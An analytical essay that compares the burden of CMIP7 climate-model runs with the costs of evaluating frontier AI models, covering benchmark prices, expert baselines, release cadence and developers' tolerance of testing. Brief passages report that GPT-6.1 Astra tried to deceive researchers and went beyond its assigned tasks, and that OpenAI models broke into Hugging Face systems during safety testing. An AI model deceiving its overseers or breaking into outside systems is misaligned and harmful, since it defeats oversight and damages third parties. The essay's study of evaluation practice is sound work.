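Even under the narrower recommendation, models will have used different ozone data if some centres repeat the run and others can't. Shared inputs are meant to prevent such differences. CMIP asked any centre that ran both versions to share the results, which would show how much the difference matters.

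A month later the suppliers found a similar jump in the nitrogen data. Comparing the control and historical files on either side of 1850 would probably have exposed both errors before any centre used the files.

### What a faulty input costs

The estimate below assumes that a dozen centres have to repeat the 172-year historical run because of a faulty input, each using a mid-sized model like EC-Earth3. It uses that model's CMIP6 figures of 1,213 core-hours and 44.1 million joules per simulated year, and 9.87 simulated years a day including delays. It also assumes €0.02 per core-hour, the EC-Earth institutes' average of 244 useful simulated years per person-month, and the 3 GB of converted output per simulated year that the E3SM team reported for its own model.

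| | One centre | Twelve centres |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated years | 172 | 2,064 |
| Computing | 209,000 core-hours | 2.5 million core-hours |
| Price of computing | €4,200 | €50,000 |
| Energy | 2.1 megawatt-hours | 25 megawatt-hours |
| Converted output to replace | 0.5 TB | 6.2 TB |
| Staff time | 0.7 person-months | 8.5 person-months |
| Running time | 17 days | 17 days, if they run in parallel |

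At €8,000 per person-month, staff would cost about €68,000, bringing the total to nearly €120,000. This is a low estimate because the person-months probably leave out much of the work of reconverting and rechecking the output. A centre that had already completed the three historical runs needed for the DAMIP experiments would have to repeat all three.

Individual models also differ widely from the average. For the most detailed British model in CMIP6, a single repeat would take 101 million core-hours, forty times as much as the twelve mid-sized models together. It would cost about €2 million and take about 17 months. "Repeat if possible" is a reasonable request to centres with mid-sized models, but a centre running a model this detailed would almost certainly have to decline.

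Repeating the 400-year control run as well would have added 41 days and nearly €10,000 of computing for each mid-sized model, so CMIP's quick correction of its ozone advice saved these centres more than the work of repeating the historical run once.

A late input wastes less computing than a faulty one but can cause a longer delay. The inputs for the first two scenarios arrived about ten weeks after the end of January, while the repeated run takes 17 days. Holding back the data for months to look for every possible error would therefore have been a mistake. Testing each dataset in a full 172-year run before release would not clearly help either, since everyone would have to wait at least 17 days for the result. Organisers could run simple checks on the files for every release, which would take far less time.

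### Late scenarios and the studies that depend on them

The suppliers of land-use, ozone and nitrogen data could not prepare all seven scenarios at once, so they began with the two that centres were to run first. In October 2025 CMIP promised the inputs for these two by January. Greenhouse gas concentrations were ready in December and emissions in January, but the land-use data did not arrive until 24 February. CMIP then expected the ozone and nitrogen data on 10 March, but they came on 10 April. Part of the difficulty is joining the scenarios to past emissions, which CMIP describes as complex and time-consuming.

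The work also depends on very few people. When CMIP announced the land-use data for these scenarios, it thanked two suppliers by name, and it thanked two other people for the aerosol data. By 11 July 2026, ozone data were available for four of the seven scenarios.

Other projects were waiting for the results. ISIMIP, which studies the effects of climate change on areas such as farming and water, corrects each model's systematic errors before using its output. It works out the correction by comparing the historical run with observations, then applies it to the future scenarios. In a November 2025 survey, about 14 centres said they intended to supply the control run, the historical run and the first two scenarios by 1 July 2026. In April, ISIMIP's coordinators wrote to modelling teams to say they had "not yet given up the hope" of contributing to the next IPCC report. They asked the teams to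 send any finished control and historical runs immediately, so they could prepare the corrections while the centres were still running the scenarios.

All the inputs were available on 14 April, which left centres 11 weeks until the 1 July deadline. At EC-Earth3's CMIP6 speed, the two scenarios and a repeated historical run would take about 34 days if run one after another. Such a model could just meet the deadline if conversion went smoothly. The most detailed British model would have needed about eight months for a single scenario.

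Converting and publishing output also caused problems. In April 2025 CMIP had assured centres that adapting to its new output rules would not be "onerous". In February 2026 the checking program was still a test version that had been run on little CMIP7 data, and in mid-April the minimum version of CMOR needed for publishing had not been released. The publishing system opened less than four weeks before ISIMIP and others hoped to have the output.

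Most of the 14 centres probably missed that date. Hausfather (2026), in *The CMIP7 emissions scenarios*, wrote at the start of September that modelling groups were "just getting started" on the full scenario simulations. By mid-November some results existed. *All things CMIP7* (2026), from EERIE, a European project that builds detailed ocean and climate models, announced a seminar on output that centres had submitted to the archive or that was "on the way", including output from a Met Office model. EERIE did not say how many models this covered, and it remains unclear how many centres had published output by the end of 2026.

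The delays have already changed how others plan their work. CORDEX, which turns global projections into regional ones, planned to change its protocol and models as little as possible to meet the IPCC's deadlines, according to slides published by ESA. CLIVAR, an international ocean and climate research programme, is holding a three-day workshop in January 2027 to analyse whatever CMIP7 runs are available by then. It hopes the workshop will lead to papers before an IPCC deadline on 15 March, which leaves about nine weeks to write them.

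### Asking centres to report their energy use

In October 2025 CMIP added a request of a different kind. It asked all centres taking part in the Fast Track and the MIPs to report the energy their simulations used, so that it could estimate the carbon footprint of CMIP7. The questions build on the CPMIP performance measurements and come in three tiers:

- **Tier 1** covers the basic figures, such as the computer used, the simulated years, the core-hours, the amount of data, the energy mix and the data centre's overhead.
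- **Tier 2** adds the model's configuration and performance, which help to explain the Tier 1 figures.
- **Tier 3** asks for more detailed measurements that can reveal bottlenecks.

CMIP called Tier 1 mandatory in October 2025 but only "strongly recommended" it by February 2026. By then, its task team on energy use and carbon footprint had sent out a spreadsheet with detailed guidelines and a step-by-step introduction. This follows some of the advice Acosta and colleagues gave after CMIP6, since centres received the definitions before most of them had run the scenarios and can record the figures as they go.

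Tier 1 seems worth the effort because a centre's computing staff should already have most of the figures. But none of the measurements CMIP named covers staff time or the weeks a centre spends waiting for inputs. CMIP7 may therefore end with a much better estimate of its emissions than CMIP6 had, but still have no record of the burdens centres complained about most.

### Running projections as a regular service

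Several climate scientists think better tools won't solve the underlying problem, which is that researchers are doing routine production work. Governments, companies and climate services need up-to-date projections in a consistent form at predictable times, while researchers need the freedom to change their models and try experiments that may fail. CMIP has to serve both groups with the same people and computers.

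Stevens has proposed the most radical change. He wants a separate operational infrastructure to produce the projections, while CMIP leaves the IPCC's timetable and returns to research. According to the Max Planck Institute for Meteorology's summary of his 2024 commentary, he thinks using a research infrastructure for routine work "short-changes society and suffocates scientific creativity". Dunne and colleagues cite him and a 2023 paper by Jakob, Gettelman and Pitman, *The need to operationalize climate modelling*, for the argument that a more sustained use of climate models could serve assessments and climate services better.

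*Towards provision of regularly updated climate data* (Hewitt, Flato and colleagues, 2025) proposes making the change gradually and from within CMIP. Suppliers would extend the historical inputs every year, and centres would run matching simulations of the recent past. Every five years, centres would also produce new projections, timed for the Global Stocktake, in which countries review their progress under the Paris Agreement. Centres would not need a new model for each round. CMIP would first test these activities on a small scale, starting with the yearly inputs, and could later hand them to a "semi-operational" service that used some of CMIP's existing infrastructure. The MIPs would continue as research.

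A commentary in *Nature* led by Vaishali Naik, who co-leads CMIP's forcings team, focuses on the inputs. CMIP summarises the proposal as moving from updates every five to seven years to yearly releases. Naik and Hewitt each contributed to the other's paper, so their proposals are parts of one plan. The two proposals differ from Stevens's mainly on how separate the service should be from CMIP, and on whether CMIP should build it up or others should create it independently.

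Stevens's version would relieve research centres more, provided the new service had its own staff and computers. If the same centres had to run it, they would have a permanent production job instead of one every few years. Hewitt and colleagues recognise that regular delivery needs steady funding, but they do not say how much of the work would stay with the centres.

Yearly updates are also cheap only if the earlier data stay unchanged. Adding one year to an existing historical run on a model like EC-Earth3 would cost about €24 in computing, though staff would still have to prepare and publish the extension. If the suppliers also revised the earlier data, a centre would have to rerun all 172 years to stay consistent, at a computing cost of about €4,200, and then convert and publish the whole run. Hewitt and colleagues do not specify whether the yearly updates would include such revisions.

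The strongest practical argument for the change is that it would make the timetable predictable. In January 2025, CMIP told centres that it expected the IPCC to confirm its schedule at the end of February. In October 2026, governments failed for the sixth time running to agree on when to publish the reports, according to Carbon Brief's *Q&A* (2026). By then, CMIP had spent 20 months working towards disputed deadlines. A fixed five-year cycle would let projects such as ISIMIP plan their work in advance, although it alone would not make the ozone data arrive on time.

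Dunne and colleagues reply that neither the modelling capabilities nor the infrastructure for such a service exists yet at any single centre, nationally or internationally. They therefore designed parts of CMIP7 so that an organisation outside research could take them over later. They object to the timing more than to the idea. Dunne and Hewitt co-chair the CMIP Panel, and both signed the proposal for a gradual change.

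Some of the groundwork has since begun. In April, Dunne (2026) reported in *Coupled Model Intercomparison Project (CMIP) and WCRP-ESMO Infrastructure Panel (WIP)* that CMIP had secured support from the Copernicus Climate Change Service to extend the historical inputs. CMIP's priorities for the following year included a trial of yearly extensions and a permanent panel for forcing data, while the five-year projections were still a concept. CMIP had no formal agreement with the federation that runs its archive, and had not settled whether a regular service would need a different one. Much of the work on models, infrastructure and inputs still depended on in-kind contributions from national funders.

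## What evaluation costs a frontier AI developer

Outside testers publish what they pay to run a model through a test, but developers reveal little about their own staff time and delays. CMIP7's energy reporting has much the same gap. The costs that can be estimated are small compared with the cost of training a frontier model, but they recur with every release, and some developers now release models every few weeks.

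A developer's participation burden has six parts:

- computing for the model's attempts at each test, and for any second model that grades them
- test environments, meaning the tasks, software and secure machines that somebody has to build and maintain
- experts who grade answers, do the tasks themselves for comparison, or act as red-teamers, who try to make the model misbehave
- the developer's own staff, who run tests and support outside testers
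- days added before release
- disclosure of information about an unreleased model and its weaknesses

A simple formula covers the parts that have a price:

yearly cost = (releases × tests × runs per test × cost per run) + staff time + set-up

A run is one pass of one model through all the tasks in a test. Staff time includes experts' time, and set-up includes building and replacing tests. The formula excludes delay and disclosure because they have no agreed price.

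### What one run costs

In many current tests, the model works as an agent on a task instead of answering a question. It takes a step, such as running a command, reads the result and decides on the next step. Developers charge by the token, a piece of text that is often shorter than a word. An agent rereads the growing record of its work at every step, so a long task can use a hundred times as many input tokens as output tokens.

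*Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues, 2025) tested nine models on nine benchmarks (standard sets of tasks) in coding, web navigation, science and customer service. The 21,730 attempts cost about $40,000, or $1.84 each. *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (2026), using prices from the same leaderboard, reports a median cost of roughly $800 to run one agent through eight of the benchmarks.

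Those averages hide large differences. *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026), an article that collects prices from many benchmarks, found that the cost of a single run on the leaderboard varied by four orders of magnitude. The table gives some of its figures.

| Benchmark | What the agent does | Cost of one run |
|---|---|---|
| TAU-bench Airline | Handles airline customers' requests | $0.31–180 |
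| GAIA | Answers questions that require research and tools | $7.80–2,829 |
| MLE-Bench | Enters 75 machine-learning competitions | about $5,500 |
| PaperBench | Reproduces 20 research papers from scratch | about $9,500 |

Software benchmarks can also be expensive. *EarlyEval* (2026) reports that running SWE-bench Multimodal once, a set of programming problems that involve images, cost more than $1,000 for two of three frontier models and more than $2,200 for the most expensive.

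Artificial Analysis, an independent testing company, runs new models through an index of about ten benchmarks. In late 2025 a full run cost $1,201 for Google's Gemini 3 Pro and $1,888 for Grok 4, according to *Google's Gemini 3 Pro and Nano Banana Pro boast best-in-class multimodal reasoning*. In 2026 it cost $4,970 for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 and $9,940 for its Claude Fable 5, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 costs twice as much*. Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6 Astra (max)* page lists a cost of $3,013 for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. The company changed the index several times over this period, so these totals do not show a clean trend.

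Artificial Analysis' most prominent figure for the newest models is a cost per task, which its *Claude Fable 5.2 (max)* gives as $26.54 for Claude Fable 5.2. Multiplying this by the number of tasks would give far too high a total, because the figure is an average weighted by each test's share of the score. The company's *Intelligence Benchmarking* lists nine tests that add up to 6,252 attempts per model, including repeats. About 4,000 of these are questions that the model answers without tools. They should cost much less than the long tasks, but they account for only a quarter of the score.

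Token counts give a better estimate. Fable 5.2 used 28.3 billion input tokens and 275 million output tokens. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* page lists prices per million tokens of $8 for input, $40 for output, and $0.20 for input that the system has already processed and stored.

1. Output: 275 million × $40 per million = $11,000.
2. Input, if all of it came from storage: 28.3 billion × $0.20 per million = $5,660.
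3. Input, if none of it did: 28.3 billion × $8 per million = $226,400.

The full run therefore cost between about $17,000 and $237,000. If 90% of the input came from storage, which is plausible for agents that keep rereading the same record, the total would be about $39,000. A tester who forgets to switch on storage could pay several times as much for the same result.

### What multiplies the cost of a run

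AI models have a setting, usually called effort, that controls how long they reason before answering. Raising it increases cost, much as raising the resolution of a climate model does. Artificial Analysis (2026) found that Claude Opus 5.5 scored 35 at low effort, at $0.98 per task, and 58 at maximum effort, at $10.04 per task. A tester who chooses low effort to save money may therefore badly underestimate what the model can do.

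Cost also depends on the scaffold, the software that lets a model use tools and keeps track of its work. *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* cites an experiment in which agent configurations differed 33-fold in cost on identical tasks. Spending more did not reliably produce better results. On one web-browsing benchmark, an agent scored 40% for $1,577, while another, with a different model and scaffold, scored 42% for $171.

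Most published prices are for a single run, but an agent may succeed on one attempt and fail on the next. *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* describes a case in which performance dropped from 60% on a single run to 25% when the agent had to succeed consistently across eight. Running the Holistic Agent Leaderboard eight times would raise its cost from $40,000 to about $320,000. CMIP7's Fast Track includes repeat runs for much the same reason, since results can differ from one run to the next.

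Testers also have to move to harder tests as models improve, and harder tests take longer. GPT-6 Astra cost $1.67 per task on the version of the index behind its $3,013 total. *GPT-6.1 Sol replaces GPT-6 Sol* (Artificial Analysis, 2026) gives a cost of $3.26 at the end of September 2026, and the cost was $6.24 on the version launched in October. Some of this increase may come from a change in the calculation. In June, the company was dividing the total bill by the number of tasks, which gave cheap questions more influence on the average (Artificial Analysis, 2026).

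Developers may also test a model several times during training. Some outside evaluators want more of this, because a dangerous model could do harm inside the company before its release. Testing at five points during training would take five times as much computing as testing once.

### Experts and new tests

METR, a non-profit that measures the length of tasks AI agents can complete, needs people to do the same tasks for comparison. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025) used more than 800 of these human baselines, totalling 2,529 hours. The participants had about five years of relevant experience on average, according to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. At $150 an hour, a rate METR assumed for expert work in another study, the baselines would cost about $380,000.

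METR can compare every later model with the same baselines, so the cost per model falls as long as the tasks remain useful. But METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) notes that most of the original tasks took people eight hours or less and that METR must build new ones as models improve. Baselines for longer tasks are much more expensive. On the longer tasks in the study by Kwa and colleagues, only 286 of 558 human attempts succeeded. If half the attempts fail and take as long as the successful ones, one successful baseline for a 40-hour task takes 80 hours and costs $12,000, and baselines for 100 such tasks cost $1.2 million.

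Running agents on long tasks is also expensive. In a study of AI research work, METR let each of six models spend up to $10,000 on a single task, according to The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric*.

Tests quickly become too easy for frontier models. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* announcement reports scores of 98% on a set of very hard mathematics problems, 99.9% on a set of puzzles and 100% on a test of exploiting software flaws, so none of the three can now measure much further improvement. When Artificial Analysis adopted a set of 70 research-level physics questions, it dropped 30 because seven frontier models had solved them in all five attempts.

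Chris Canal, who runs the testing company EquiStamp, said in Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026) that replacing one security benchmark with a harder version would require unpublished software vulnerabilities. A single one can cost $50,000 to $100,000, and he would be bidding against governments. One frontier developer told him that its model could find new ones on the open internet, which would be cheaper but would raise obvious safety problems.

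Grading also costs money. Artificial Analysis uses human graders for a test in which models build interactive 3D scenes. PaperBench uses a second AI model as the grader, which costs $66 per paper with a small model or about $830 with a larger one. Grading all 20 papers with the larger model would cost about $16,600, about twice the $8,000 cost of having the agent reproduce them.

### Staff, waiting and disclosure

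An outside tester examining a model before launch needs access, instructions and someone to call when the system fails. For example, Artificial Analysis worked with Anthropic to evaluate Claude Opus 5 before its release (Artificial Analysis, *Opus 5*, 2026). Each additional tester needs some of the same help, often from the few employees preparing the launch.

How many days an evaluation takes depends heavily on the testers' access to the model. One of the coding tests in the Artificial Analysis index requires 396 attempts per model. If each took 44 minutes, Fable 5.2's average for the index, running them one at a time would take 12 days, while running 50 at once would take about six hours. But Axios reports that several testers often share one connection with a cap on usage, and that some get only days with a model instead of weeks. A developer could raise the cap so that the same test finishes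 sooner, but this would use computing capacity that it may want for something else. Access to supercomputers made a similar difference in CMIP6.

The cost of a day's delay is hard to estimate. Suppose a developer expects a new model to earn $1 billion a year, or $2.7 million a day. Each day of delay would cost it less than that, because most customers would keep paying for the old model or buy the new one later. If a tenth of the expected revenue went to a competitor, a two-week delay would cost $3.8 million.

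The burden of disclosure is even harder to measure. An outside tester may learn when a model will launch, what it can do and how its safeguards fail. Testers also keep material from developers. For example, 60% of the Artificial Analysis index now uses private questions or answers so that developers cannot train their models on them. The developer and the tester therefore have to negotiate an agreement about who sees which prompts and results.

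Testing can also do harm directly. In July 2026, Axios reported that OpenAI's models had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during safety testing. The cost of evaluation therefore includes secure test environments and the response when one fails.

### One release worked through

The example below estimates the cost of evaluating a fictional flagship release. OpenAI named at least 11 tests when it announced GPT-6 Astra and is unlikely to have listed every safety test, so the example assumes 50. It assumes each test is run five times at $2,000 per run, close to the cost of the more expensive software benchmarks. The hours for staff and red-teamers are guesses, priced at METR's rate of $150 an hour. Set-up costs cover one set of human baselines as large as METR's and ten unpublished vulnerabilities at $75,000 each.

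| Item | Calculation | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Model runs | 50 tests × 5 runs × $2,000 | $500,000 |
| Red-teamers and graders | 1,000 hours × $150 | $150,000 |
| Developer's staff | 15 people × 160 hours × $150 | $360,000 |
| **Each release** | | **$1.01 million** |
| Human baselines | 2,529 hours × $150 | $380,000 |
| Vulnerabilities | 10 × $75,000 | $750,000 |
| **Set-up, each year** | | **$1.13 million** |

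Labour costs more than computing if the tests are short questions, and less if they are long agent tasks. At $100 per run, roughly the average per benchmark implied by the $800 median, the model runs would cost only $25,000, and labour would make up 95% of the cost of evaluating each release. If every test cost as much as PaperBench, the runs would cost $2.4 million and labour would make up less than a fifth of the total.

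These are the prices customers pay. A developer runs tests on its own machines and spends less than it would charge a customer, although it can't use those machines for training or paying customers at the same time. The computing figure is therefore closer to what an outside tester would pay than to what the developer spends.

*AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* puts the cost of training a frontier model at $50 million to $100 million, without showing the basis for the range. Evaluating each release in the example would cost 1–2% of that, or 2–4% if the release also had to cover the whole year's set-up costs. If the newest models cost more than $100 million to train, the share is even smaller. The cost of computing is therefore a weak argument against a modest shared protocol. Developers are more likely to have a good case against one on grounds of staff, delay or disclosure.

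### How release frequency multiplies the bill

Google DeepMind released four models in seven weeks in autumn 2026, according to Artificial Analysis' *Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon* (2026). Artificial Analysis covered the first in *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) on 30 September, exactly seven weeks before the fourth model. The three gaps between releases averaged about 16 days, a pace of 22 models a year. Google had earlier released four of its smaller, cheaper models in 106 days, according to Fortune's *Google shipped four Gemini Flash models in 106 days* (2026), or about ten a year by the same count. The table applies the worked example to both rates and to a rate of one model a quarter.

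| Releases a year | Evaluating releases | Set-up | Yearly total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | $4.0 million | $1.1 million | $5.2 million |
| 10 | $10.1 million | $1.1 million | $11.2 million |
| 22 | $22.2 million | $1.1 million | $23.4 million |

Set-up matters less as releases become more frequent, because developers can reuse the same tests for each new model until the tests are no longer useful. But each model needs more staff time, so 22 releases a year would require 330 person-months in the example, or more than 27 people working full time. A month of testing would also last almost twice as long as the gap between releases, so the team would usually have two models to test at once.

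Successive releases may share much of their training, which would make evaluation a larger part of the cost of each. If the four Gemini models came from one training run that cost $50–100 million, evaluating all four would cost 4–8% of that. Many updates are also small. The fourth model scored one point higher on the index than Gemini 4 Carbon, released three weeks earlier. OpenAI replaced GPT-6 Sol with GPT-6.1 Sol after seven days. Requiring developers to repeat every test for every update is the simplest rule to write, but it penalises frequent small releases, and a developer could avoid the cost by calling an update something other than a release.

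CMIP phases are years apart, so a centre that struggles with one has time to recover before the next. An AI developer facing a similar list of requests might have to start again two weeks later.

### Paying for the same test more than once

*AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* describes how a developer, an academic group, an auditor and a journalist might each pay to run overlapping benchmarks on the same models. They usually publish only a final score, so the next tester cannot reuse the detailed results. The article does not measure how often such overlap occurs, but there are examples. OpenAI reported GPT-6 Astra's results on Terminal-Bench 4.0, Terminal-Bench-Science and AutomationBench, and Artificial Analysis has versions of all three in its index. GAIA appears in both the Holistic Agent Leaderboard and the leaderboard from which *EarlyEval* takes its cost figures.

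Some of this repetition is worthwhile, because a second tester can catch mistakes and a developer has an interest in good scores. But the second result is a useful check only if both testers ran the test in the same way. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* describes how Claude Fable 5's safeguards blocked some test questions. Testers who used the model through its programming interface could count a blocked question as a failure or send it to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. Artificial Analysis recorded a switch to the older model on roughly 8% of its tasks. Two testers could therefore publish different scores for Fable 5 on the same questions without either making an error.

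These examples involve public benchmarks, and once a model is on sale the tester pays for the runs. The developer's burden grows when several testers want private access before launch. If three government institutes each asked for a test of hacking ability with its own scaffold, scoring rule and report, the developer would have to arrange secure access and explain its safeguards three times. The computing might be cheap, but the same specialists would have to handle all three requests in the same few weeks.

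### Costs that developers do not publish

Developers do not appear to publish any of the following:

- the internal cost of the computing they use for evaluation
- the hours their employees spend on tests and on supporting outside testers
- what they pay red-teamers and other experts for each release
- the number of outside requests they receive, and how far those requests overlap
- the number of days that evaluation added before a launch

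The number of days that evaluation delays a launch would be the most useful figure for anyone designing a shared protocol, but only if developers recorded the reasons for the delay separately. Otherwise, designers could not distinguish the protocol's burdens, such as a week spent waiting for a tester to get access, from its benefits, such as a week spent repairing a dangerous fault that the test uncovered.

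## How much more evaluation AI developers would accept

No frontier AI developer has published a limit on the evaluation it would accept. CMIP asked climate centres how many simulated years they could run, but an AI developer asked a similar question would have good reason to give a low figure, because that figure could become a requirement. Developers' past behaviour is better evidence. It suggests that they could easily pay for more testing and could spare more staff if the work were spread over the year. They are likely to resist anything that delays a launch or gives information to competitors.

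The pressure a developer was under matters as much as what it did. A company that gives in to a government shows that it can bear a burden, but not that it would do so willingly. Volunteering shows only that a company will accept a burden on terms it has chosen.

### Money

When developers publicly object to outside testing, they mostly cite launch dates, trade secrets and unclear rules. They rarely mention cost, which makes sense if evaluating a release costs about $1 million and training the model costs far more. But nobody has yet asked developers to pay for a large shared protocol, so their silence about cost is weak evidence that they would accept the expense.

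A recent decision by Anthropic gives some idea of the sums a developer will redirect to safety. According to Rojas (2026), in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*, the company is moving more than 100 technical employees from work on new capabilities to projects focused on alignment, which means making models behave as their developers intend. At the $150 an hour that METR assumed for expert work, the cost would be:

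100 people × 1,920 hours a year × $150 = $28.8 million a year

That is more than the $23.4 million a year in the earlier example of a developer with 22 releases. Actual pay at a frontier developer is probably higher.

However, Anthropic chose these projects and will keep the results, and better-behaved models are worth more to its customers. A developer benefits less from spending money on tests that someone else designed, especially if the tests mainly help outsiders compare it with its competitors.

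### Staff

The same transfer suggests that a large developer can find enough people, because the example with 22 releases needed about 27 full-time employees, roughly a quarter of the number Anthropic moved.

Finding the right people is harder, because outside testers mostly need help from the few specialists who are preparing the launch. A pretraining researcher can't necessarily fill in for those specialists.

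METR ran a pilot in early 2026 in which it assessed the risks from AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR thanked employees of all four companies in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* for the "substantial effort" they had put into a process that had no template, but it did not report how many hours this took. Later rounds should take less effort if the process stays the same, but CMIP's centres found that organisers kept changing the specifications.

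Anthropic appears willing to host several groups at once. Its *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) names SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture as evaluators alongside METR, and mentions early talks with Hugging Face and others. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's policy chief, argued that repeatable tests and evaluators' expertise matter as well as access. Repeatable tests would also save staff time, because a developer would not have to explain a new set-up for every model.

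### Time with a model before its launch

Outside testers have usually had days or weeks to test a model. The Financial Times reported in April 2025 that OpenAI had given some testers only days with its latest models, compared with several months in the past. One person who had tested GPT-4 said that some of its dangerous abilities were discovered only two months into testing. OpenAI replied that automated tests had sped up its process. METR had about three weeks with OpenAI's o3 model that spring, which it called a relatively short time.

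OpenAI kept working with outside evaluators. METR (2025) evaluated GPT-5.1-Codex-Max before its release in November 2025. But if the Financial Times was right, OpenAI cut testing time when testing conflicted with the launch schedule, even though the company could easily have afforded longer tests.

METR's pilot avoided this conflict because METR deliberately did not tie it to any public release, so none of the four developers had to hold back a product during the assessment. It ran from 16 February to 16 March 2026. The developers gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the raw text of the models' reasoning.

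Periodic assessment is probably the easiest way to get more time from developers, and it also covers risks that arise inside a company before anything goes on sale. But it can miss a model that is finished and released between two rounds. A test meant to stop a dangerous launch has to happen before the launch, when developers' time is hardest to get.

### The EU's code of practice

The European Union has made evaluation an ongoing duty. Its code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, gives developers a recognised way to comply with the EU's AI Act. Signatories with the most capable models agree to evaluate them for serious risks, to give evaluation teams adequate time, computing and access, and to bring in qualified outside evaluators. They don't need outside evaluators if the model is similar in safety to one that has already gone through the process, or if they search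 for a qualified evaluator but find none.

Technology trade groups objected to compulsory outside assessment in drafts of the code because they thought it went beyond the Act. Most leading developers signed the final version anyway, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Mistral. Google signed but warned that steps that slow approvals or expose trade secrets could hold back AI in Europe. Elon Musk's xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, which contains the evaluation duties, so its main objection was evidently to other parts of the code. Meta refused to sign, arguing that the code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the Act.

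These signatures are good evidence that developers accept evaluation in principle when a law backs it. They are weaker evidence that developers would accept a shared protocol, because the code lets them choose most of the tests and evaluators and judge what counts as adequate time, while a shared protocol would make many of those choices for them.

Meta refused the European code in 2025 but joined METR's pilot a few months later and gave METR access to its internal models. The pilot was demanding, but Meta could leave at any point before it approved the use of its information, and METR would not have told anyone that it had left. Meta may have been less worried about testing than about a commitment it could not leave.

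### Access for the US government

On 2 June 2026, President Trump signed an executive order calling for a "voluntary framework" to give the US government access to the most capable models up to 30 days before release. An earlier draft had set 90 days. The order ruled out using it to create a licensing requirement.

Ten days later, the Commerce Department applied export controls to Anthropic's Fable and Mythos models, and Anthropic had to withdraw both until 1 July. Brennan Center (2026) called the measure a "chaotic federal ban" on foreigners' use of Fable 5. On 26 June, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of trusted partners, at the government's request. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, called this "bad news" and promised to work towards a general release as fast as possible. The government approved a broad launch by 8 July.

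The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that the framework is voluntary in name only, because OpenAI had just seen what happened to Anthropic. The think tank is a critic of the administration, but the order of events supports its argument. OpenAI's compliance therefore shows that a developer can survive a 12-day restriction on a major launch, but not that OpenAI would agree to one without a threat. The restriction was also partial, since the trusted partners could use the model throughout.

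The 30 days of access need not delay a launch if the developer would spend a month on its own checks anyway, because the government can test the model at the same time. It would delay the launch if the developer had to stop improving the model during the government's tests or had to wait for an answer. Google's four releases in autumn 2026 were about 16 days apart, so 30-day windows would have overlapped. If the government reviewed only one model at a time, a developer could release at most 12 a year, compared with 22 at Google's pace.

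Outsiders can't tell which of these applies. The administration reportedly finished the framework in early August but did not publish it. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) lists some of the unknowns, including which models the framework covers and whether it stops developers from sharing models with other governments. (Conner also wrote the Center for American Progress article, so the two sources are not independent.) A ban on sharing would be a serious obstacle to any international protocol, even one that required little of developers.

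The uncertainty itself seems to have been a burden. PYMNTS's *Tech Companies Scramble to Respond to Shifting White House AI Policies* (2026) reports that the proposed vetting system made some people in the industry long for the previous administration's approach to regulation. They had supported Trump's promise of light regulation, so their reaction suggests that some developers would prefer a larger burden they can plan for to a smaller one that changes without warning.

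By late September, the White House had moved to a gentler arrangement. Six AI companies signed a voluntary accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight, according to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026). They promised to work with independent auditors or evaluators. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summarised the terms as an invitation to press ahead and "police yourselves". Such a general promise is easy to sign, so it adds little evidence about how much testing developers would accept.

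### Delays that developers chose

Developers have also held back models on their own initiative. The table sets these delays beside the ones the US government brought about.

| Delay | Length | Who decided |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic withdraws Fable and Mythos | 19 days | US government |
| OpenAI limits GPT-5.6 to trusted partners | 12 days | OpenAI, at the government's request |
| OpenAI shelves GPT-6.1 Astra | Permanent; a successor followed in mid-November | OpenAI |
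| Anthropic postpones pretraining of its next model | At least six weeks | Anthropic |
| Anthropic waits before using a new frontier model for capabilities research | 14 days per model | Anthropic |

OpenAI confirmed on 28 September 2026 that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra because the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'*). In internal tests, the model had tried to deceive researchers and had gone beyond its assigned tasks. OpenAI had planned to launch it in October and expected a major improvement over GPT-6 Astra (Gangwar, 2026, *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*). But OpenAI still had new products to sell, because it had released GPT-6 Astra earlier in September and two more new models a week before the cancellation.

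Amodei (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the company had moved the start of pretraining, the first and longest stage of building a model, from November to January. The delay was mainly to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights, the files that contain the trained model. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, reports that no security incident prompted the decision and that Anthropic would wait longer if necessary. Amodei called a six-week delay "very substantial" because leading American developers are rarely more than a few months apart.

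Both decisions show that developers will give up time for safety. They are much weaker evidence that developers would accept a delay imposed by a shared protocol, because each company controlled almost everything that makes a delay damaging. OpenAI cancelled a model shortly after launching others. Anthropic postponed a stage that comes long before a launch, while its existing models stayed on sale. Both companies knew exactly what was wrong or what they wanted to improve, and could decide when the work was finished. An outside tester might delay a launch at the worst moment, for a reason the developer thinks is mistaken, with no clear end date.

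A company can also gain from announcing its own delay, because a voluntary delay can make it look unusually careful. It would not stand out in this way if every developer had to accept the same delay. Anthropic's shares rose by about 8% in early trading on the day of the essay, according to a Reuters report cited by Parekh (2026), in *AI*. One morning's trading is weak evidence, though, and investors may have been reacting to something else.

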